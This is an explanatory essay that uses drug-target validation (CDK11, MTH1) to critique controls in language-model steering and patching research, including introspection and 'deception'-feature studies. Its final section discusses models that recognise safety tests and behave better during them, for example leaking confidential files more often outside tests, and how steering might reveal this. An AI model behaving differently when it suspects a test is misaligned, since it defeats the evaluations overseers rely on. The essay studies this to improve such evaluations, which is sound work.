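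### OTS964 and the resistance mutation

One of those drugs, OTS964, was supposed to block a kinase called PBK. After finding that cells without PBK were just as sensitive to it, the researchers looked for its real target. *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers* (Julian, Crozier and colleagues, 2025) recounts how. The researchers grew cancer cells that could survive the drug and searched them for mutations. Every resistant clone had a mutation in the kinase CDK11, and putting those mutations into fresh cells was enough to make them resistant.

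A resistance mutation gives the strongest evidence that a compound acts through a particular protein. An inactive control changes the compound, and a knockout removes everything the protein does. A resistance mutation changes only how well the compound binds to the protein, which still works in the cell. The compound, its dose and all its off-target proteins stay the same, so if the effect disappears, it must have depended on that binding. The method also works for proteins that cells can't live without, such as CDK11. A simple knockout of CDK11 would have killed the cells before anyone could test the drug on them.

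Julian and colleagues used one of the mutations to check the drug's effects one by one. OTS964 made cells leave unwanted stretches in hundreds of RNA messages and cut the message for the DNA repair gene *BRCA1* to a tenth of its normal level. The mutation reversed both effects, so the drug causes both through CDK11. The mutant protein no longer protected the cells when the researchers also disabled its kinase activity, so the cells need CDK11 to work as a kinase.

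A resistance mutation can even make up for mediocre selectivity. OTS964 inhibits CDK11 with an IC50 of 49 nanomolar and its relative CDK9 with an IC50 of 650 nanomolar. That 13-fold difference is well short of the usual standard of 30-fold, so from these numbers alone, a biologist couldn't rule out that the drug's effects come from inhibiting CDK9. But inhibiting CDK9 can't explain an effect that a resistance mutation in CDK11 abolishes.

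Resistance alone is weaker evidence of a drug's target, because cells can also survive by pumping the drug out or by changing something further along the pathway. There is also direct evidence that OTS964 binds CDK11, including a crystal structure of the drug in CDK11's ATP pocket. The Chemical Probes Portal's *OTS964* page now lists it as a CDK11 inhibitor, although a reviewer there noted in 2022 that some papers still called it a PBK inhibitor.

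Finding the right target doesn't guarantee a good medicine. Julian and colleagues developed another selective CDK11 inhibitor and a genetically engineered mouse that lets them separate the harm caused by blocking CDK11 from the harm caused by effects on other targets. The inhibitor caused widespread harm by blocking CDK11 itself, so a more selective compound would not fix the problem.

### The dispute over MTH1

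The enzyme MTH1 breaks down oxidised building blocks before a cell can put them into its DNA. Tumours tend to produce more of these building blocks than normal tissue does, so blocking MTH1 looked like a way to kill cancer cells and spare normal ones. In 2014 researchers reported that the MTH1 inhibitors TH588 and TH287 killed cancer cells, and that knocking down MTH1 had similar effects.

In *Proteomic profiling of small-molecule inhibitors reveals dispensability of MTH1* (2016), Kawamura, Kawatani and colleagues found MTH1 inhibitors with a different chemical structure. Two of them inhibited the enzyme with a $K_i$ of about 0.1 micromolar, but halving the survival of a common cancer cell line took 65 and 35 micromolar. TH287 changed the cells' proteins in the same way as drugs that attack tubulin. Tubulin forms microtubules, the fibres that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Earlier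 researchers had tested TH588 on 87 other proteins and found few effects, but nobody had tested it on tubulin.

Kawamura and colleagues showed that their compounds bind MTH1 inside cells at 300 micromolar, far above the doses in the survival test, so those lower doses may not have blocked it fully. Kettle and colleagues at AstraZeneca had stronger evidence, since two of their inhibitors bound MTH1 in cells better than TH588 did and still slowed growth less. They also found that cancer cells with MTH1 completely knocked out grew normally. Of two RNA interference molecules that both removed MTH1, only the one from the 2014 work killed cells.

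Samaranayake, Huynh and Rai (2017), in *MTH1 as a Chemotherapeutic Target*, defended the original idea, which Rai's laboratory had helped to develop. They made several objections:

- Losing MTH1 causes only a few DNA breaks per cell, which the sceptics' tests on whole cultures could miss.
- In a fast-growing culture, a few cells that keep their MTH1 can take over within days.
- Kawamura and colleagues used up to 30 micromolar of the TH compounds, when 10 or less is enough to kill cells.
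- Many of the sceptics' cell lines lacked working p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing.
- None of the sceptics had tested tumours in animals.

They also accepted that TH588 might have off-target effects alongside its effect on MTH1.

Gul, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) later answered some of these points in *The MTH1 inhibitor TH588 is a microtubule-modulating agent that eliminates cancer cells*. They made a large pool of lung cancer cells in which different cells had lost different genes, grew it in 4 micromolar TH588 for 18 days, and looked for gene losses that helped cells survive. Many of the 42 genes they found help build or control the spindle, the microtubule structure that separates the chromosomes.

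The screen was likely to give an answer about cell division because the researchers had chosen to disable 1,000 cell-cycle genes and 500 kinase genes. Some of the genes also act well downstream of the drug. Losing p53, for example, helped cells survive because p53 normally stops them dividing again after a slow division, not because TH588 binds p53. Live imaging provided better evidence, showing that microtubule growth slowed within minutes of adding the drug.

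Gul and colleagues then knocked out MTH1. The cells grew normally, and TH588 harmed their growth and spindles as much as before. These cells had working p53, so a lack of p53 can't explain the result. Kettle and colleagues' knockouts were complete, so their result is also hard to explain by cells that kept MTH1 outgrowing the rest.

The objection about animals is harder to dismiss, but it concerns a different question, whether tumours in the body need MTH1. A tumour shrinking under TH588 wouldn't show that the drug works through MTH1, because it would reach tubulin in an animal too. Some tumours may still need MTH1, but the best evidence for that comes from RNA interference, which has its own off-target effects. The claim that TH588 kills cultured cancer cells by blocking MTH1 is much weaker.

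### Steering again with the target disabled

Removing a target from a model requires a more specific claim than a label usually provides. For example, a researcher might claim that steering along a direction makes a model refuse requests by raising its internal estimate of harm. This implies that some later component uses the estimate to produce a refusal. The researcher can find that component, disable it and steer along the direction again. If refusals rise as much as before, steering causes them through a different mechanism.

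Switching the component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, is similar to a knockout, but it also removes whatever else the component does. A closer match to the CDK11 mutation would be to run the model without steering, save the component's output, and hold it at those values while steering. The component then makes its ordinary contribution, which the added vector can't change.

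Holding the output also gives a simple measure of how much of the effect runs through the component. Let $B(\alpha)$ be how often the behaviour appears at steering strength $\alpha$, and $B_C(\alpha)$ how often it appears when the researcher holds component $C$ at its unsteered values. The share of the effect that depends on $C$ is

$$m = \frac{B(\alpha) - B_C(\alpha)}{B(\alpha) - B(0)} .$$

If steering raises refusals from 10% to 70%, but to 64% when the component is held at its unsteered value, then $m$ is 6/60, so the claimed route would account for only 10% of the effect. The calculation is easiest for a single next token, because the steered and unsteered texts soon diverge and the saved values no longer match the steered text.

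A model can also compensate for a missing component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier work in which later components, normally inactive, took over when researchers disabled another one. An effect that survives a knockout is therefore not conclusive. Holding a component at its normal values seems less likely to trigger this compensation, since its output is never missing.

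### Effects through unused pathways

Makelov and colleagues were mainly interested in a different problem, which arises with activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the output of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output replacing that component's new output. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the landmark's location.

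Subspace patching substitutes only part of the activation. For one direction $v$ of length 1, it changes the activation $h_B$ on the second prompt to

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v ,$$

where $h_A$ is the activation on the first prompt. If the answer changes, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the location along $v$.

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can go wrong. Take a direction $u$ that differs between the two prompts but that no later part of the model reads. Take another direction $w$, at right angles to it, that could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts. The model uses neither to tell the prompts apart. Now patch along their combination, $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$. If the prompts differ by $\delta$ along $u$, the result is

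$$h_B' = h_B + \frac{\delta}{2}\,(u + w) .$$

The change along $u$ has no effect, but the patch also moves the activation along $w$, where the prompts never differ. This movement changes the answer through a pathway the model wasn't using. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Patching the whole component would reveal it, because that changes the activation along $u$ by $\delta$, doesn't change it along $w$, and has no effect on the answer.

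*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites researchers who found such a direction in a real model, in a task where the model has to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. Patching along the direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

The problem is most likely in MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. These layers compute far more numbers than they pass on, so many directions in their activations don't affect their output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer.

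Steering can move the activation along $w$ without using the unread direction $u$, because adding any vector that overlaps with $w$ does this directly. A direction made by averaging differences between prompts is less likely to overlap with $w$, because the activation's component along $w$ is the same on both sides and cancels out. No such cancellation occurs for an SAE feature or a direction trained to produce the largest possible effect.

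Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers change a few of a model's weights to make it state a different fact. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, much as OTS167 works just as well in cells that lack its target. The edits may work by creating a new route to the answer.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how common the illusion is in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that they thought such effects could still be meaningful. Under another reading of the same mathematics, the layer might contain two genuine representations of the variable whose effects normally cancel, and patching might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because similar pairs would have to exist in nearly every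 MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model.

The disagreement partly depends on what a researcher wants to know. An effect through an unused pathway shows what the model can be made to do, but it is poor evidence of what the model does without intervention, which is what a feature label is usually meant to describe.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a model's usual activations into harmless ones, which don't affect its behaviour, and "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. Checking the size of the change won't tell them apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along one direction can activate an unused pathway even though it is never larger than the natural difference between the two prompts.

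Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole component isn't a perfect test either, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole component. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* therefore scores possible detectors on cases where the correct verdict is already known.

Researchers can also reduce the risk when they choose the direction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for parts of the activation that vary independently, without considering how strongly patching them changes the output. The paper argues that this avoids combinations like $u + w$. The method also avoids using the same measure to choose a direction and to judge it.

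### What counts as a second tool

When researchers can't remove a target cleanly, they can use a second tool for the same target as another check. Chemists call this second tool an orthogonal probe, and using one is part of the "rule of two". It helps because two unrelated molecules are unlikely to share the same off-target protein. The new MTH1 inhibitors provided this check when they blocked the enzyme without killing many cells.

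Agreement between two probes is weaker evidence that the target is responsible when the probes are less independent. The calculation for inactive controls works here too, with $q$ as the chance that a second probe would produce the same effect through an off-target protein. If the second probe produces the effect, the probability that the target is responsible rises from 50% to $1/(1+q)$. That is 95% if $q$ is 0.05, but only 67% if $q$ is 0.5, and $q$ could easily be that high for two kinase inhibitors that both fill the ATP pocket.

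Interpretability researchers have three obvious candidates for a second tool. The least independent is an SAE retrained from a different random starting point, or seed. It learns from the same activations with the same objective, so if the sparsity penalty favours simple cues over reasoning in the first SAE, it will in the second too. Retraining is more like making a fresh batch of the same compound than finding an orthogonal probe. It can show that a feature was an accident of one training run, but it can do little to confirm the feature's label.

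A direction made from contrasting prompts doesn't depend on a dictionary, so it is a better check on an SAE feature, but its independence depends on the prompts. If someone compares worked solutions with web text both to find a "reasoning" feature and to build a steering direction, both tools may respond to words like "wait". Researchers should use different texts for each and report the cosine between the two directions. Xu and Sun's two ways of building framework vectors gave nearly identical directions, so they amount to a single tool.

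A written prompt is the most different of the three, because it adds no vector and is unlikely to push activations far from their normal range. But the model may simply do what the prompt asks. If it becomes more cautious when told to be cautious, we learn that it can follow the instruction, but not which internal variable makes it cautious the rest of the time. Prompts are probably most useful as a positive control, as they were for the ethical frameworks.

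### Do features recur across training runs?

Chemists know that two probes for MTH1 have the same target because MTH1 exists whether or not anyone has made a probe for it. For a feature, the SAE supplies both the tool and the initial description of the tool's target, so researchers first need to know whether another SAE would find the same feature.

A second SAE often doesn't find the same features as the first. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature of the 500-million-token SAE, and 29% did at 50 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token SAE's level at 25 million. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct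 a model's activations about equally well with mostly different features.

More data helps only under certain conditions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will learn the same features if, among other conditions, training finds the best possible solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. There can easily be more than one best solution. If activations spread evenly around a circle, for example, a pair of axes describes them equally well however it is rotated, so each training run may settle on a different pair.

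This may be part of what happens in practice. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained with different seeds learn substantially different features. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. The real target would then be the subspace, and a claim about one direction in it would be too specific, like a claim about BRD4 that rests on JQ1.

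Similar directions are not enough for two features to be interchangeable as tools. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this more directly on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired every feature with its closest counterpart in each of the other four. Li then removed a feature, removed its counterpart in a separate run, and compared the two changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

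$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} .$$

The sums run over a set of test images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

| Setting | Pairs with closely matching directions | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
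| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 79% | 70% | 58% |

No pairs passed by chance when Li shuffled the counterparts or when the second SAE had random directions, and only one did when the second SAE had learned from random data. Many features are therefore not just accidents of one training run. But the results vary widely between settings, and even in the best setting, about 40% of features failed with at least one of the other SAEs.

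A direction determines what a feature adds to the activation, but the feature also has to be active on the same parts of an image and to the same degree. Li compares what two features contribute at the layer where they act. The error there, defined like $\epsilon$, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ measures how well their activations agree across image parts, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the error is 0.56, so a pair that looks closely matched would fail comfortably. This cheap calculation predicted the outcome wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It isn't a complete substitute for the full test, since one pair agreed at the layer (0.18) and repeatedly disagreed at the output (0.45).

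Li also tried replacing a feature with a combination of several features from the other SAE, in case that SAE had split it up. This hardly helped, raising the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to at most 1,852. The result doesn't fit well with the idea that unstable features are just different axes in a shared subspace, although a combination with fixed weights can't reproduce every difference in when features activate.

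These results come from image models, with SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not apply to language models. The SAEs in the worst setting also used 552 features at a time, compared with 76 in the best, so some of the instability may come from poor SAEs. The test would work on a language model with little change.

If a feature has no counterpart in other dictionaries, the other SAEs may have missed something real, the model may represent it as a subspace, or the feature may be a product of one training run. A second tool can't show which explanation is right, because there is no agreed target for both tools to act on. Researchers also can't remove the target until they identify it another way, such as by finding a component that carries it. They can still report that adding this vector to this model makes it write about hair, because that claim is about the vector and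 doesn't depend on whether the feature recurs.

When OTS167 turned out not to work through MELK, biologists lost an explanation of the drug but could still study MELK. Interpretability researchers are in a worse position when a feature fails to recur, because its label may not describe anything.

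## Three disputed uses of steering as evidence

Good controls matter most when steering is the main evidence for a claim about what happens inside a model. Researchers have steered models to find out whether they can introspect, whether they are sincere when they deny having experiences, and how they would behave if they didn't suspect they were being tested. In each case, an off-target effect could look exactly like the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

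### Asking a model about an injected concept

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence that it can introspect, because its training data are full of people describing their own thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore tested several Claude models with concept injection, which involves changing a model's activations and asking it about the change.

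To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activation for a prompt asking about dust and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, named the right concept, and said it had detected a thought before naming the concept. The order mattered because a model steered towards dust could otherwise start writing about dust and infer from its own text that something was wrong.

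Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models almost never claimed to detect an injection when Lindsey had injected nothing.

Lindsey also ran several controls. To check whether the vectors simply make "yes" more likely, Lindsey injected them while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". It said "yes" no more often than it did without the injection. In another control, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust without claiming a detection. The detection rate was still 18%. Random vectors led to claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials, and only when their length matched that of a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

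This is a more careful set of controls than many steering experiments have. The dispute is mostly about the unrelated questions.

### The drift towards "yes"

Godet tried a simplified version of the experiment on small open models and argued in *Introspection or confusion?* that steering merely confuses them. Godet measured $L$, the log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no", when the models were asked about injected thoughts and when they were asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. In a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters, stronger steering raised $L$ in much the same way for both questions. At a certain strength, the model answered "yes" about injected thoughts and "no" about the sum, but this could happen even if steering affected every question alike.

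Suppose the log-odds of a "yes" start at −4 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for the question about the sum, and steering adds 5 to both. The chance of "yes" rises from 2% to 73% on the first question but only from almost nothing to 0.1% on the second, so an experimenter who counts answers will see no change there. Lindsey's control is a count of this kind. It rules out a large general bias towards "yes", but not an equal shift that only shows up on questions where the model was less certain to begin with.

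Sridharan made the comparison in log-odds on 14 open models in *Introspection or entropy*. The score for each model was

$$\Delta L_{\text{detection}} - \Delta L_{\text{factual}} ,$$

where each $\Delta L$ is the change caused by the injection. The average was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero, but single models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14. Across questions, the best predictor of the change was where the model had started. A firm "no" moved towards "yes", and a firm "yes" moved towards "no". Steering seems to make these models less sure of whatever they would have said.

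The average of zero could hide a real effect. If firm answers move the most, and the model's answer about the shape of the Earth is firmer than its answer about injected thoughts, the factual question should move more than the detection question. Subtracting the factual question's shift would then hide a real effect on detection. Sridharan also tested seven depths in each model, and an effect confined to one depth, as in Opus 4.1, could disappear in an average. A better comparison would use control questions whose log-odds start near the detection question's.

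### Control questions that could have moved

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Latent Introspection*. They also switched the steering off before asking the question. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the model could find traces of the injection only in its stored results from the exchange.

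When they simply asked about an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with one and 0.2% without. When the prompt also included a document about how a model might introspect, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%, a shift of 39.1 percentage points. They asked several kinds of control question under the same conditions:

| Question | Example | Largest shift in "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
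| Injected concept | Did someone inject one? | 39.1 |
| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| Matter of taste | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Obvious fact | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 |

The questions about obvious facts are a weaker control than they seem. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. The same multiplication would raise a 1 in 100,000 chance of "yes" to only about 0.08%, which is consistent with the last row. The confusing questions are a much better control because the model was unsure enough for its answers to shift. They did shift, and with some of the other documents they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

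Two other results favour Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so this model was not responding to just any disturbance. And when they listed nine concepts and asked which one they had injected, the model's choices carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17, which a general drift towards "yes" can't explain. The model never picked cats or bread correctly, but it was almost always right about programming.

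A model could still name the injected concept without introspection. An injection may leave the concept more active in the stored results, which would make its name a likelier answer whether or not the model detects the interference. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) make this objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The model also did about as well when it was falsely told in the prompt that someone had retrained its weights, which counts against a precise kind of self-knowledge.

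In their own controls, Lederman and Mahowald kept the style of Lindsey's prompt but changed the question. In one version, they told Qwen3-235B that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half the trials, then asked whether he was doing so. Without steering, the model always answered "no". With steering, it said "yes" in 12% to 16% of its coherent answers at the layer where the problem was worst, compared with 30% to 60% when asked about thoughts injected into the model itself. At one setting, it said in 29% of its answers that it had hands and could feel them.

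Steering makes the model more willing to accept strange claims presented this way, which an experiment with only ordinary factual questions would have missed, but the effect on the real question was larger. Godet's objection to rates applies here too, but Lederman and Mahowald also estimated the odds of "yes" at each layer of both their models. When they asked about injected thoughts, the odds rose far above normal in the middle layers, even in trials where the final answer was "no". When they asked ordinary questions with the answer "no", steering mostly lowered the odds, the opposite of what Godet saw in small models. This is probably the best evidence that the effect in large models is more than confusion.

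Another control asked the steered model whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation it could read. Steering gives the model no information about the other one, yet at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the layers where the two rates differed as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew this claim after finding that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and that an equally long prompt about the model itself lowered the rate of "yes" answers just as much.

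That sensitivity to wording may partly explain why people disagree about the basic result. Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of up to 32% in Llama 3.1 405B, while another attempt is titled *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*. For smaller models, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, agree with Godet that steering biases the answer towards "yes" whatever the question.

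### What the model detects

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, investigated how an injection changes the model's answer. They first tested whether a single "yes" direction was responsible in Gemma3-27B. If it were, and steering with concept A minus concept B produced a "yes", then steering with B minus A should push the model away from "yes". But for 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detects, steering with either difference led it to report an injection.

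This rules out a simple push along one line but not confusion, which could blur an answer whichever way the vector points. However, among pairs of concepts the model rarely detects, both differences worked in only 3.2% of cases, so the vector's content must matter somehow.

Macar and colleagues then traced a circuit in which some features respond to disturbances in various directions and switch off later features that keep the model answering "no". This comes much closer to showing that the effect runs through the claimed route than any count of answers could. It would count against a general bias toward "yes" only if those later features don't also suppress "yes" on unrelated questions. They also found that the low detection rates partly reflect reluctance. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

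Even if the model detects something, it seems mostly unable to identify it. When Qwen3-235B claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also switched the steering off just before the model began to answer. Detection claims were about as frequent, but at the middle and later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that correct names often appeared because the vector directly made the word more likely in the answer.

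The discussion of *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* proposes a stricter test that asks about one concept while injecting another. Sridharan ran a similar test on 14 models. None was significantly more likely to say "yes" to a question about oceans when injected with a vector for oceans than with one for something unrelated.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell that the disturbance was internal. Reading an odd prompt and having one's activations changed are closely related, like the two kinds of ethical reasoning in the competing-target test. The researchers added trials in which they tampered with the text and left the activations alone. Three open models could not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart. A model that only notices that something is odd would pass Lindsey's test but fail this one.

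Godet later proposed a test that avoids "yes" and "no" answers. The experimenter injects a vector into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. Confusion would only lower the score, since every option is equally likely. Small models did well, but their accuracy fell to chance when Godet asked which sentence they preferred. These results made Godet much less sceptical. Hahami and colleagues recommend a similar test. Such tests deal with the bias towards "yes", but not with Singh and colleagues' objection. Godet agreed that the model might simply be picking the sentence that seems more abstract or that stands out.

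For large open models, the evidence supports the claim that an injection at some layers changes the answer to a question about injections by more than general confusion would, probably because the model detects something unusual. The evidence that the model can identify the concept, or tell that the disturbance came from inside, is much weaker. It is harder to say whether this holds for Claude. The 20% figure for Opus 4.1 counts only trials in which it named the concept correctly, and Singh and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment on that model.

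### "Deception" features and reports of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what experience they were having, if any. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of them almost never did so after other prompts, such as one about the history of the Roman empire, but the seventh, Claude 4 Opus, also described experiences in most trials with the Roman prompt.

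None of that depends on steering. Berg and colleagues used steering to test whether the models were only playing a part. They chose SAE features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels about deception, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", or about roleplay. In each trial, they picked two to four of these features at random, turned them all down or all up, gave the model the prompt about focusing, and asked it to answer honestly whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials with the features turned down and 16% with them turned up. They found the same pattern when they tested six features one at a time.

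If the model were acting when it claimed to be conscious, turning up features for acting should have produced more such claims, but it produced fewer. Berg and colleagues suggest that, taken at face value, this result means the model may be acting when it denies having experiences. They don't claim that it is conscious.

All of this assumes that the features act on deception, and Berg and colleagues ran three controls that bear on that assumption. They repeated the steering after the three comparison prompts, and the model never claimed an experience in 20 trials of each kind. They take this to show that the effect is specific to the focusing prompt. But the difference between 16% and 96% is a 126-fold change in the odds. If the chance of a claim after the Roman prompt were 1 in 10,000, the same change would raise it only to 1.2%, and 20 trials would still produce no claims more than three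 quarters of the time. The control therefore rules out an intervention that makes the model claim consciousness in every setting, but it can't show whether the effect depends on the focusing prompt or whether steering changes the odds equally after every prompt, with a much lower starting chance of a claim after the comparison prompts.

They also steered the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people into common errors. A language model judged 44% of the answers truthful with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up, and turning them down gave the higher score in 28 of 29 subject areas. This is the best evidence that the features are related to honesty, but it lacks a score without steering. If the unsteered model would have scored 44%, turning the features up made it less truthful and turning them down had no effect. If it would have scored 60%,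 both interventions made it less truthful, though turning the features up had the larger effect. Steering might also lower accuracy by damaging the model's general abilities, which would make it wrong without making it deceptive.

Developers train chatbots to deny being conscious, so turning the features down might loosen training of every kind. The last control addresses this rival explanation. Berg and colleagues asked the model for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the features turned down, the averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.35, so the model's other restrictions seem to have held, which counts against a general loosening. But turning the features up raised the toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05, a sign that the features do more than their labels suggest.

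Refusing to write something violent is also not very similar to denying consciousness. A closer comparison is with other things that chatbots routinely deny, such as having a body, a childhood or a favourite food, where the right answer is known. If turning the features down makes the model more honest, it should still deny that it has hands. If turning them down removes a habit of issuing disclaimers, the model may start to claim that it has hands, as Qwen did under Lederman and Mahowald's steering. The question about consciousness can't be tested this way, because nobody knows what an honest answer to it would be.

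Berg and colleagues also don't report steering with random directions or with features unrelated to deception. Both controls would be easy to add, and the results might be surprising, since the Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" also changed how the model described itself in ways that its label didn't predict.

Steering with negative values raises another problem, because a feature's activation in most SAEs can only be zero or positive. Turning a feature down to −0.6 therefore goes past switching it off and pushes the model in a direction that no text produces through that feature. Someone wrote the feature's label from texts that activate it, so the label doesn't describe the effect of pushing the other way. The 96% came from negative values like these. Setting the features to exactly zero would be a gentler test and much easier to interpret.

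In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) told Qwen3-4B to keep a word secret, asked for the word, and counted a refusal to reveal it as deception, though many people would call that following instructions. Using transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, they collected 112 features that changed the answer when steered. Turning down the ten most common features made the model reveal the word every time. But turning them up also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been keeping it secret, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these features produce deception.

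Lim and colleagues compared the ten features with random groups drawn from the same list of 112, and the ten had clearly larger effects. This is a sensible way to find which deception features matter most, but it can't show that features with this label differ from others. They acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature and that they tested only one strength.

Berg and colleagues found features that strongly affect what Llama says about its own consciousness after one kind of prompt. The claim that its denials are insincere requires those features to be selective for deception, but the controls don't establish that. The controls also don't show that Llama's claims of experience are roleplay. Berg and colleagues say they can't rule out a partial loosening of the model's training.

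### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would in ordinary use. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe steering as a commonly proposed defence and cite 2025 work on it by Nguyen and colleagues. In its simplest form, an evaluator builds a direction from the contrast between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, then steers the model away from the "test" end. The evaluator treats the model's behaviour under steering as a sample of how it would behave with real users.

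Suppose a model leaks confidential files in 2% of test runs, and in 12% once the evaluator uses steering to suppress its awareness of the test. The model may have been behaving better because it recognised the test, or the steering may have made it less cautious. Prompts that look like tests contain more dangerous requests, more implausible stories and more reasons to distrust the person asking than ordinary prompts do. A steering direction built from them could easily capture some of the model's caution, and a less cautious model leaks more files whether or not it had been adjusting its behaviour for the test.

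An unselective steering direction can also give an evaluator false reassurance. Reasoning models often write that they may be in a test, so an evaluator may judge the direction by whether the model stops mentioning tests. A direction that suppresses only those words would pass, just as a feature for the word "wait" can pass as a feature for reflection. The model would still detect the test and behave well, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that its good behaviour was genuine. This is the more dangerous of the two mistakes, because evaluators are less likely to look for the cause of a good result.

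The evaluator could compare the direction with directions for the closest alternative explanations: distrust of the user, the sense that a story is made up, and the recognition of harm. If suppressing distrust raises the leak rate to 11%, the 12% result provides very little evidence about tests.

The evaluator can also borrow the biologists' trick of removing the target. In conversations where the model has no suspicion of a test, there should be no awareness to suppress, so a selective direction should change nothing. Let $B$ be the log-odds of a leak. The effect that plausibly runs through test awareness is then

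$$\left(B_{\text{test, steered}} - B_{\text{test}}\right) - \left(B_{\text{use, steered}} - B_{\text{use}}\right) .$$

If leaks rise from 2% to 12% in both settings, the difference is zero, and the direction is acting through something else, much as OTS167 did in cells without MELK. It is hard to find conversations that offer the same incentive to leak but that the model doesn't treat as possible tests. If it treats some of them that way, the second bracket will include part of the real effect, and the estimate will be too low.

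A positive control would also help. Someone could train a model to behave differently whenever it sees a particular sign that it is being tested, so that the evaluator knows how it behaves without the sign. Steering should then restore that behaviour while the sign is still present. A direction that fails to do this shouldn't be trusted on a model whose behaviour in use is unknown. Success would be weaker evidence, because a difference trained in deliberately may be easier to undo than one that arose on its own.

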